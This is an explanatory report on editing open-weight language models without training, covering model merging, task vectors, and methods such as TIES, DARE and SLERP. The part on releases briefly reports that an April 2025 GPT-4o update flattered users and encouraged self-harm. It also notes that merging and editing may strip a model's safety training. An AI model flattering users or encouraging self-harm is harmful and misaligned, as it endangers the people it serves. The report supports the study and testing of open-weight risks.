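# Changing open-weight AI models without training: model merging and weight arithmetic

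## What does it mean to change a released model without training it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight language models. The usual way to change one is to train it further on new data. But the downloaded file is essentially a long list of numbers, and people can also edit those numbers directly: they can average them with another model's, add or subtract the change that someone else's training made, repeat some of the layers, or overwrite part of the file with a computed correction. Researchers call these methods training-free. The best known is model merging, which combines two or more models into one.

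### What training does

A language model is a neural network. It turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers (a few dozen in most models), and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Each layer consists mostly of matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of the connection between two nodes of the network. Two models of the same design can run on the same code and differ only in their weights. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

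Training finds the values of a model's weights. The developer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient, a list of how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The developer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with a new batch, many thousands of times in a long run. This requires data, accelerators (mostly GPUs) with enough memory to hold the gradients and other bookkeeping alongside the weights, and time, because each step starts from the result of the last.

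Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. For general-purpose models, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further gradient training of an existing model on new data. It turns a base model into a chatbot, a coding model or a model for medical notes.

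Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute publishes every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-weight base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. From that base, the institute made a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Fine-tuning to produce the first Think model took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, all 56 days would cost $2.75 million.

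Fine-tuning uses much less text than those nine days suggest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the 7-billion-weight Olmo model and 45 billion for fine-tuning the whole family, which is less than one percent as many. Fine-tuning took nine days partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. The pipeline also already included weight arithmetic. Ettinger and colleagues ran one stage of base training twice in parallel, merged checkpoints, and tested the results before choosing which to keep.

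Two other kinds of altered model are common on sites such as Hugging Face, the main public hub for model files. One is the adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to each large matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to train. People often publish the adapter by itself, as a small file that users load on top of the base model or add into its weights.

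Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically eight or four instead of sixteen, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper machines. It adds no abilities and usually makes the model slightly less accurate, but a model hub will list every quantized copy as a separate model.

The general word for a published model that someone has made from another, whether by fine-tuning, adapter, quantization or merging, is a derivative.

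### Four families of training-free change

- Combining parents. Average a model fine-tuned for code with a model fine-tuned for Japanese, and the result may write code from Japanese instructions.
- Adding or subtracting task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights; take the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text, subtract it from the base model, and the base model becomes less toxic.
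- Restacking layers or assembling experts. Take a model of 32 layers, repeat the middle sixteen, and you have a model of 48; or set parts of several fine-tuned models side by side as "experts", with a router that sends each token to a few of them.
- Editing one model's matrices. Compute a correction to a single matrix so that the model now places a company's head office in a different city.

The examples of Japanese code and toxic text come from *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis that also describes merging as appealing because people can do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a GPU, and with much less expertise than fine-tuning takes. The first two families overlap, since averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base gives the same result as adding half of each task vector to the base. Task vectors are still a separate family because one can also subtract them,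 or add them at a strength other than one half.

The parent models in a merge (the checkpoints being combined) must have the same architecture. In practice they should also come from the same base model, because otherwise the average is usually worthless. All four families depend on earlier training that somebody paid for, since the arithmetic rearranges what gradient descent has already put into the weights.

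### Where "training-free" stops

In this report, a method is training-free if it produces the new weights by arithmetic, copying or a closed-form edit (a formula evaluated once, without repeated small improvements), and if nobody runs gradient training on the resulting model. Quantization also fits this definition, but it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so it is a different subject.

In practice, most merging methods need something besides the parents' weights, most often a good merging coefficient, the number that multiplies a task vector before it goes into the sum. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, compared eight merging methods and found that the basic one, task arithmetic, was very sensitive to this number. People therefore try several values, score each merged model on held-out examples, typically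 about a thousand, and keep the best. With many parents there are too many combinations to try, so most researchers use one coefficient for all the task vectors. Evolutionary merging instead uses a search program to improve the merging recipe over many rounds, which Crisostomi notes takes thousands of evaluations.

| Method | What it needs besides the parents' weights | Training-free here? |
|---|---|---|
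| Simple averaging | Nothing | Yes |
| Task arithmetic | The base model's weights, and test scores for choosing the coefficient | Yes |
| Evolutionary merging | Thousands of test runs | Yes, but the test runs belong in the cost |
| RegMean | Statistics of each parent's internal activity on sample data | Yes |
| Fisher merging | Gradients of each parent, which show how much each weight matters | Yes, narrowly |
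| AdaMerging | Gradient descent on the coefficients, using unlabelled test inputs | No |
| WUDI-Merging | No data, but often gradient descent to compute the merged weights | No |
| RandOpt | Test scores for a large number of random weight changes | No |

Fisher merging counts as changing a model without training because it uses gradients only to measure the parent models, then combines them in a single weighted average. AdaMerging does involve training, since it adjusts the merging coefficients by gradient descent, which amounts to gradient descent on the merged model along very few directions.

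Other writers define the boundary differently. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining networks "without additional training", but their survey includes methods that tune on held-out data or need Fisher statistics. *ReForge* (2026) discusses WUDI-Merging as training-free merging, while *ACE-Merging* (2026) points out that such methods often rely on iterative gradient descent. Crisostomi uses the looser phrase "little or no optimization". *Weight Weaving* (2025) is stricter and treats even tuning the coefficients as unrealistic, because people who merge models in deployment may have no evaluation data to tune on. It proposes a method that doesn't need such data.

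RandOpt is a borderline case because it uses no gradients, as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) stresses, but can take as much computation as training. It repeatedly adds random noise to a base model's weights, scores each result, keeps the best few and has them vote on each answer. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that RandOpt mostly matches or beats standard fine-tuning methods when given the same amount of computation, and one of the paper's demonstrations ran on a cluster of 200 high-end Nvidia chips. Its good results also depend on fifty models voting, and the method is much weaker with a single model. RandOpt should qualify on a literal reading of "without training", but it has little in common with averaging two weight files on a laptop.

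The strongest evidence against the label concerns people who do have some data. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the examples that merging researchers set aside for choosing coefficients and trained the merged model on them instead. They tested image classifiers on nine tasks and language models of up to four billion weights on four tasks. For all four merging methods they tried, ordinary gradient descent on the weights beat the best coefficients found by any of three search methods. With unlabelled test images, their smallest image model reached 82.4% accuracy when they trained the weights and at most 65.4% when existing methods tuned only the coefficients.

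Adjusting the coefficients did not clearly save time or computation either. For the image models, gradient descent on the coefficients took more of both than gradient descent on the weights. For the language models, the trial-and-error searches took longer than training because the model had to generate its answers again for every trial.

However, Yang and colleagues found that searching for coefficients worked better with two tasks and extremely few examples, because a handful of coefficients cannot overfit the way millions of weights can. They also found that starting from a merged model gave better results than starting from the base model. The experiments suggest that, for small models like the ones tested, someone with a GPU and a modest set of examples can usually do better by merging and then training a little. Strictly training-free methods matter most to people who have the weights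 but little computing power or data.

### A release that nobody can take back

That group could be large, and it can keep growing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and cannot be rolled back in the same way. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop casual users but not anyone who already has one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release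 "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

A release is permanent, but people can keep changing the model. The developer tests one checkpoint before publication, yet releasing it also gives people everything they will be able to make from it, including merges with models that others have yet to publish. Tse and colleagues accept this in principle. They want developers to assess a distribution of possible variants before release, and they list merging and model editing, along with fine-tuning, among the changes that a worst-case test of safeguards should cover.

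They also argue, though, that at the frontier the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill. If training-free methods work well, fine-tuning becomes much less of a barrier and only the difficulty of running the model remains, but the barrier stays about the same if these methods mostly recombine abilities that people could already download. The benefits also depend on how well the methods work, since a group without a cluster that wants a model for a neglected language needs a way to improve models with little computing power as much as anyone does.

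*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. That gap gives a scale for judging improvements made without training. An improvement equal to several months of progress would close it, but gaining one point on a benchmark would make no difference.

Judging whether such a change is worthwhile depends on three quantities, each of which is easy to measure badly. The first is the capability gained, which should be measured against the best parent rather than the average of the parents, because anyone who can merge the parents can also just use the best one. The second is the change in behaviour, which includes what the model will agree to do, what it refuses, and whether a parent's safety training survives arithmetic that nobody designed to preserve it. The third is the time and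 computing required, which includes the test runs used to choose a good coefficient and the fine-tuning of the parents, as well as the arithmetic itself, which may take only a few minutes.

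## Why can the weights of two models be averaged without breaking them?

The models in a merge should share a base model because a weight's effect depends on the units it connects, and two networks trained separately can use the same unit for different things. Fine-tuned versions of one base mostly keep the roles that pretraining gave their units, so averaging combines weights that do similar jobs. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train dozens of times.

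### The same position can hold different things

Each hidden layer of a network consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the previous layer's outputs and passes it on. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Researchers call this permutation symmetry.

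Averaging can break two networks that compute the same function if their hidden units are in a different order. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its outgoing weight. The network then adds the two results. Suppose both weights of unit 1 are 1 and both weights of unit 2 are −1. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3, so the output always equals the input. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes all four weights zero, so every output is zero.

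Suppose two layers compute W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P turns W₁ into PW₁ and W₂ into W₂Pᵀ, and the output stays the same. A layer with d units has d! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^55109 equivalent arrangements for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Chance determines which arrangement a training run produces, so two independent runs will practically never end up with the same one.

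### Linear mode connectivity

Researchers often picture the loss (the error that training reduces) as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Training moves downhill into a low region, or basin. To find out whether two trained networks W₁ and W₂ lie in the same basin, one can walk from one to the other in a straight line and measure the loss on the way:

W(a) = (1 − a)W₁ + aW₂, with a running from 0 to 1.

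The plain average is the point a = ½. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of the two ends:

barrier = maxₐ L(W(a)) − ½[L(W₁) + L(W₂)].

If the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" here is a solution found by training). In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured classification error instead of loss at 30 evenly spaced values of a, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

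A zero barrier is a fairly weak result, because it means only that no point on the line has a higher loss than the parents' average. The merged model can still be worse than the better parent. The definition also assumes that both parents have about the same loss on the same data. That is reasonable for two models trained on the same task, but not for a coding model and a Japanese-language model, each of which may do badly on the other's test.

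### How the evidence built up

Weight averaging is much older than language models. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites work going back to 1988 that averages successive weights from a single training run, and deep-learning researchers had adopted the practice by 2016. Averaging within one run is the easy case because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training.

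Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share before their weights can be averaged. They made two copies of an untrained network, trained each on the same images in a different random order, and measured the error of weighted averages of the two. For a small digit-recognition network, error rose by less than one percentage point. For every larger network they tried, error rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing the random starting weights was not enough to make averaging work in those networks.

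The researchers then trained a single network for a while before copying it. The barrier disappeared when they copied ResNet-20, a small image classifier, after just 3% of training, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, after 20%. They also gave ResNet-20 and another small network the full training time after copying, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the result for those networks wasn't due to later copies having less time to drift apart. Something about the early phase of training determines which basin a network ends up in.

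Fine-tuning starts long after that phase. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with classifiers trained from random weights. The fine-tuned classifiers shared a basin, had similar weights and made similar mistakes. None of this was true of the others. Crisostomi attributes this partly to pretraining, which fixes the configuration of the units.

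Wortsman and colleagues turned the observation into a method. People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings and keep only the best result. A model soup averages several of the results instead. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, 72 times on ImageNet with random settings. To build a "greedy soup", they sorted the models by accuracy on held-out images, added them to the average one at a time, and kept each only if held-out accuracy did not fall. The final soup contained five models. The last column below gives average accuracy on five harder test sets, which contain images such as sketches and unusual viewpoints.

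| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Harder test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup of 5 | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| All 72 run separately, outputs averaged | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The same recipe on a larger model, ViT-G, kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The version that did best on held-out data reached 90.72%. The gains on text were also small. With the language model BERT, the greedy soup gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two classification tasks and nothing on two others. The models are now outdated, but these experiments established that independent fine-tuning runs can be compatible, and that the average can beat every model that went into it.

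A shared basin doesn't fully explain that last result, because the lowest point on a line through a basin may still be at one end. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compared the soup with an ensemble, which runs every model and averages their outputs. Ensembles often beat all their members, so a soup that behaves like an ensemble should too. For two models, they derived an approximation in which the soup does better relative to the ensemble when the loss curves upward along the line between the parents, and worse when the parents' outputs differ and the soup's confidence is low. The approximation tracked the measured differences well after they excluded models fine-tuned with the highest learning rate (the size of each training step). The weights of those models had moved far from the base, and barriers appeared mainly among them.

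Sharing a common base makes two models likely to be compatible, but people still have to test for it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuned versions of one language model can fall into a small number of separate basins, and that models in the same basin tend to generalize to unfamiliar text in the same way. Reordering the models' units would probably not have joined these basins, because their units already lined up when compared with a matching procedure.

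### Why task vectors add

All the soup models in the table had learned the same task. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors of models fine-tuned for different tasks, so an explanation of why it works must also cover why adding the second vector doesn't harm performance on the first task.

The simplest answer assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that outputs change in proportion. Write θ₀ for the base weights, τ₁ and τ₂ for the task vectors, and g(x) for the gradient of the model's output on input x. Then

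f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ₁·g(x) + τ₂·g(x).

The second task vector has no effect on an input from task 1 if τ₂ is perpendicular to g(x) (τ₂·g(x) = 0). Checking whether τ₁ and τ₂ are perpendicular to each other is easier because it takes no data, but it is only a proxy. Two perpendicular task vectors can both have a component along g(x), and almost any two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Still, in the soup experiments, pairs of models gained more from averaging when the angle between their weight changes was closer to 90 degrees.

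Crisostomi gives a related argument from gradients. If fine-tuning consisted of one gradient step on all the data for a task, the task vector would be the gradient of that task's loss times a negative constant. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding two such task vectors to the original model would give the same result as one step of joint training on both tasks. With more steps the match is only approximate, and the error grows with the square of the learning rate. This explains why addition works after brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but gives less reason to expect it to work after a long run.

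Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the proportional approximation is enough to explain these results. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks and added all eight task vectors to the base. For the smallest model, this raised average accuracy across the tasks from 48.4% to 71.4%. When they added the same task vectors to a linear approximation of the model, accuracy was only 57.1%. The non-linear part of the network therefore contributes a good deal, and the equation above can't fully explain the improvement.

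They proposed weight disentanglement as the property that matters. For two tasks and any merging coefficients α₁ and α₂ in some range, it requires that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for every input x from task 1,

and likewise for task 2, while inputs from neither task get the same output as from the base model. Real models satisfy this only roughly. One can measure the gap by counting how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with a single task vector. For CLIP the gap was small near the base and grew once the coefficients went above 1.

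Pretraining was essential. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the same small architecture from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the model made by adding their task vectors averaged only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. How pretraining produces disentanglement remained an open question.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that weight disentanglement nearly restates the fact it should explain. They suggest that it arises because different tasks rely on different internal features, so changing one set of features leaves the other alone. They prove that completely separate features would guarantee disentanglement and would make the corresponding columns of the weight matrices orthogonal. The angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model do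 cluster tightly around 90 degrees, but random columns with that many entries would also be nearly perpendicular. The proof also relies on the linear approximation that failed for CLIP, and Liu and colleagues say that complete separation rarely holds in practice. Their mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is the main one.

Disentanglement leaves a larger gap for language models, because its definition assumes that the tasks have separate inputs, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits. A request in Japanese for a computer program belongs to both the Japanese task and the coding task, so the definition doesn't cover it. Disentanglement can explain why a merged model keeps both skills, but not why it could use them together on one request.

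Yang and colleagues describe task arithmetic as implicit regularization, meaning a built-in limit on how closely a model can fit data. With nine task vectors, every possible merged model lies in a nine-dimensional slice of a space with millions of dimensions. They trained merged image models further and split the weight change into a part inside the slice and a part outside it. Applying only the part inside changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while applying the full change raised it by 9 to 20 points. This explains why training the weights usually beat tuning the coefficients in their tests. The explanation depends on the slice containing good models, so it doesn't show why adding task vectors works in the first place.

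### When averaging fails, and what alignment can repair

These results suggest four situations in which plain averaging is likely to fail:

- The parents come from different base models. Even with identical architectures, their units will be in different orders.
- The parents have different architectures. Their weight matrices then don't correspond one to one, and may not even have the same shape. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, describe ways to convert one architecture into another first, but a common way is to train a model of the target design to imitate the original, which is no longer training-free.
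- The parents use different tokenizers (the component that splits text into tokens). Row 5,000 of the embedding matrix, which holds the numbers for token 5,000, may then stand for a different piece of text in each parent. Crisostomi lists merging across tokenizers and architectures as a direction for future research.
- One or more parents have moved far from the base. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, warn that merging becomes impractical after extensive, divergent fine-tuning. This fits the barriers at high learning rates and the small region in which CLIP's task vectors stayed disentangled.

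Permutation alignment addresses the first of these problems. It reorders the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then averages the two. Ainsworth and colleagues matched units either by how they respond to the same data or by the similarity of their weights. Matching by weights needs no data and usually took seconds to a few minutes. They also tried learning the reordering by gradient descent, which worked best but needed far more computation. Alignment removed the barrier between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but only lowered it on ImageNet. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect.

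Part of the remaining problem is that averaging imperfectly matched units weakens their signals. Yang, Shen and colleagues call this "variance collapse", and report that alignment works much less well in networks without normalization layers, which rescale the signals. The REPAIR method resets the mean and spread of each unit's activity in the merged network to values between those of the two original models, and Crisostomi notes that this greatly improves the result.

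Merging more than two networks adds another difficulty, because aligning A to B, B to C and C back to A generally does not return the original A. Ainsworth and colleagues' procedure for many models aligns each one to the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this mean may not lie in any basin. That paper instead merges the models in pairs, then merges the results. Crisostomi's method maps all the models into one common arrangement, and improved accuracy by up to 20% when merging five models.

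Aligning different pretrained models by reordering their units has had partial success. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) transferred the course of one model's fine-tuning to a different pretrained model, but mild barriers still separated the reordered source model from the target. Reordering doesn't help when two fine-tuned versions of the same base have drifted into separate basins, because their units already match. Abrantes and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of whether two models are compatible, so the practical test is still to merge them and see how well the result performs.

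## How do the main merging methods compute the new weights?

Most merging methods begin by subtracting the base model's weights from each parent's weights, but they differ in how they combine the results. An example with four weights is enough to show the differences. Parents A and B are two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The changes to their weights are far larger than in a real model, but the arithmetic is the same.

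| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Parent A | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Parent B | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Task vector A | +0.40 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Task vector B | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.01 | +0.30 |

Both parents raised weight 1, only B changed weight 2, and neither changed weight 3 much. They moved weight 4 in opposite directions, so any merged value loses some of what at least one parent learned.

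### Task arithmetic

As a formula, a task vector is

t = W_finetuned − W_base.

Task arithmetic adds up the parents' task vectors, multiplies the sum by a merging coefficient c, and adds the result to the base model:

W = W_base + c(t₁ + t₂ + …).

With c = 1, the example gives (1.10, −0.60, 0.06, 0.90). Weight 2 gets B's full change. On weight 4 the two changes partly cancel (−0.20 + 0.30 = +0.10), so it ends up between the parents. Weight 1 overshoots because it rises by 0.60, while A raised it by only 0.40 and B by 0.20. A smaller c would reduce the overshoot but also weaken B's change to weight 2, which didn't conflict with anything.

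Subtracting a task vector moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. Subtracting A at full strength gives (0.10, −0.20, 0.15, 1.00).

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task vectors and tested both adding and subtracting them. To test subtraction, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs, and subtracted each task vector from the original model. With the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the subtracted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change that matched the task vector's size in every layer lowered accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%, so the direction of the task vector matters. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on a task, cut accuracy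 on the tasks to 3.9% but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

The loss on ImageNet is small partly because the researchers chose the largest coefficient that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The main finding is how much of the other ability they could remove within that limit.

They also used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, less toxic. They fine-tuned a copy on offensive online comments, after which a classifier rated 57% of its outputs as toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on inoffensive comments did worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). The effect was much weaker in the smallest GPT-2, where subtraction lowered the toxic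 share from 3.7% to 2.5%, compared with 3.2% for a random change to the weights.

Subtraction also removed less when fine-tuning had improved the model less, as with recognising celebrities' faces. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small improvement gives a less clear direction to reverse. The method therefore works worst on behaviour that a model already shows strongly. Song and Zheng add that subtracting too much can damage general abilities, and that the effects may differ between demographic groups.

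Models merged by addition were scored as a percentage of the separate fine-tuned models' performance on their own tasks. Adding two CLIP task vectors kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average. The best model built from the eight task vectors kept 91.2% across all eight tasks, compared with 99.4% for a model trained on all the tasks together. In the same test on pairs of T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, the merged models kept 96.7% on average, and a few beat the separate models.

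Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. Suppose Amazon reviews are labelled as positive or negative, but Yelp reviews are unlabelled. To get a model that judges Yelp reviews, one can take the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, add the one for predicting Yelp text, and subtract the one for predicting Amazon text. With the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% achieved by training on labelled Yelp reviews. With the largest, the gain was 0.1 points. These experiments showed that the arithmetic can work, though mostly on narrow tasks and with models that are very small by current standards.

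### Averaging and SLERP

Linear averaging gives each parent a share, with the shares adding up to 1:

W = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + ….

Averaging in equal shares gives (0.80, −0.40, 0.08, 0.85) in the example. This is the same as task arithmetic with c = ½, or c = 1/n for n parents. Averaging can't overshoot, because every merged weight lies between the lowest and highest of the parents' values. But it dilutes changes that only one parent made. Only B changed weight 2, and the average keeps half of that change. With ten parents, it would keep a tenth. Unequal shares favour one parent in every weight. With 70% of A and 30% of B, weight 4 becomes 0.75, which is on A's side of the base value.

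SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) mixes two models along an arc instead of a straight line. If a runs from 0 to 1 and Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, then

W(a) = [sin((1 − a)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(aΩ) / sin Ω] W₂.

SLERP follows an arc because a straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside, so the average of two weight vectors is usually shorter than the vectors. SLERP counteracts this shortening. In the example, the parents have lengths of 1.10 and 1.44, and their plain average has a length of 1.24. The angle between them is about 27 degrees, so at the midpoint SLERP multiplies each parent by 0.514 instead of 0.5. The result is (0.82, −0.41, 0.08, 0.87), with a length of 1.27. SLERP resolves the conflict in weight 4 the same way averaging does, but makes each weight about 3% larger in magnitude.

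In real models the difference is usually much smaller. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged pairs of models from Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family. One model in each pair reasons at length and the other answers directly. The two models were several times further apart than the parents in two earlier successful merges, but the distance between the 4-billion-weight models was still only 7.9% of the length of the direct model's weight vector. The angle between them therefore can't be more than about 4.5 degrees, and at that angle the SLERP midpoint is less than 0.1% longer than the plain average. Consistent with this, averaging and SLERP gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and answer length. For two fine-tuned versions of one base, SLERP over all the weights at once, as in this formula, seems unlikely to behave very differently from averaging.

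### TIES: trim, elect signs, then average

Averaging dilutes a change that only one parent made, and addition overshoots where the parents agree. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method that avoids both. It has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top half turns A into (+0.40, 0, 0, −0.20) and B into (0, −0.40, 0, +0.30).
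2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. Weight 4 gets −0.20 + 0.30 = +0.10, so its elected sign is positive.
3. Average the entries that agree. For each weight, drop the changes with the wrong sign and average the others, leaving out zeros. This gives (+0.40, −0.40, 0, +0.30).

The last step is to multiply by c and add the result to the base model's weights. With c = 1, the merged weights are (0.90, −0.60, 0.10, 1.10).

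For weight 4, the merged model has B's value of 1.10, and A's conflicting change has no effect, even though it was two-thirds as large as B's. Weight 2 keeps its full change because TIES averages only over the parents that still have a change to that weight after trimming. Trimming has a drawback too, since it removed B's change to weight 1, which agreed with A's. The vote selects the sign with the larger total change, so with more parents, a single change of +0.50 would outweigh two changes of −0.20.

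Trimming makes sense only if small changes don't matter much. Yadav and colleagues tested this on eleven language tasks, using a method that fine-tunes a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. Keeping only the largest 20% of the changes gave about the same accuracy as keeping all of them. Reversing the signs of the largest changes severely hurt performance, while reversing those of the smallest 70% or 80% had little effect.

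Sign conflicts are also common. They appeared with only two parents and became more frequent as the researchers added more. Even among ten models fine-tuned for the same task, close to 80% of the weights had a conflict without trimming. The researchers suspect that a large network can learn a task in several equivalent ways, so separate training runs push the same weight in different directions. If so, a conflict doesn't always mean the tasks are incompatible.

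Electing the signs is the weakest step in TIES. In the test on eleven tasks, TIES averaged 66.4%, compared with 71.4% for the separate fine-tuned models. When the researchers replaced the elected signs with those from one model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merged model's average rose to 72.0%. Most of the loss in that experiment therefore came from choosing the wrong signs, but the only way the researchers found to get the right ones was the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid. Estimating the signs from a model trained on 32 examples per task gained at most 1.3 points.

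TIES results can also be hard to compare between papers because the details of the method vary. The formula in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) divides by the total number of parents, not just those that agree, which brings back the dilution. The paper also sets c to 0.1. With these two changes and the same trimming, weight 4 in the example ends up at 0.815 instead of 1.10, so the merged model barely differs from the base.

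### DARE: drop at random and rescale

DARE (drop and rescale) also removes most of each task vector, but it chooses what to remove at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p to compensate. One still has to combine the thinned task vectors by task arithmetic, TIES or another method, so DARE isn't a complete merging method on its own.

Take p = 0.5, so that surviving changes double. Suppose the random draw keeps A's changes to weights 1 and 3 and B's changes to weights 2 and 4. The task vectors become (+0.80, 0, −0.10, 0) and (0, −0.80, 0, +0.60), and adding them to the base with c = 1 gives (1.30, −1.00, 0.00, 1.40). Chance settles the conflict over weight 4, which has four equally likely outcomes:

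- Both changes survive, and the weight is 1.00.
- Only A's survives, and the weight is 0.40.
- Only B's survives, and the weight is 1.40.
- Neither survives, and the weight stays at 0.80.

The average of the four is 0.90, the same as in task arithmetic.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, use this property to explain why the method works. A layer mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, so if each change keeps the same expected value, the layer's output does too. The researchers could drop 90% of the changes in several fine-tuned models without much loss, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% made models noticeably worse.

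Random dropping could reduce interference because it rarely keeps both parents' changes to the same weight. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, if both parents changed a weight, there is only a 1% chance that both changes are kept. However, the changes that are kept are scaled to ten times their original size, and the method cannot favour the parent for which the weight matters more.

The proof also covers only the average over many random draws, while a merged model uses a single draw. The variance of a rescaled change is p/(1 − p) times the square of its original size. The typical error on a single weight is therefore three times the original change at p = 0.9 and about ten times at p = 0.99. A layer adds up thousands of products, so many of these errors cancel. The remaining error is harmless if the original changes were tiny but does damage if they were large.

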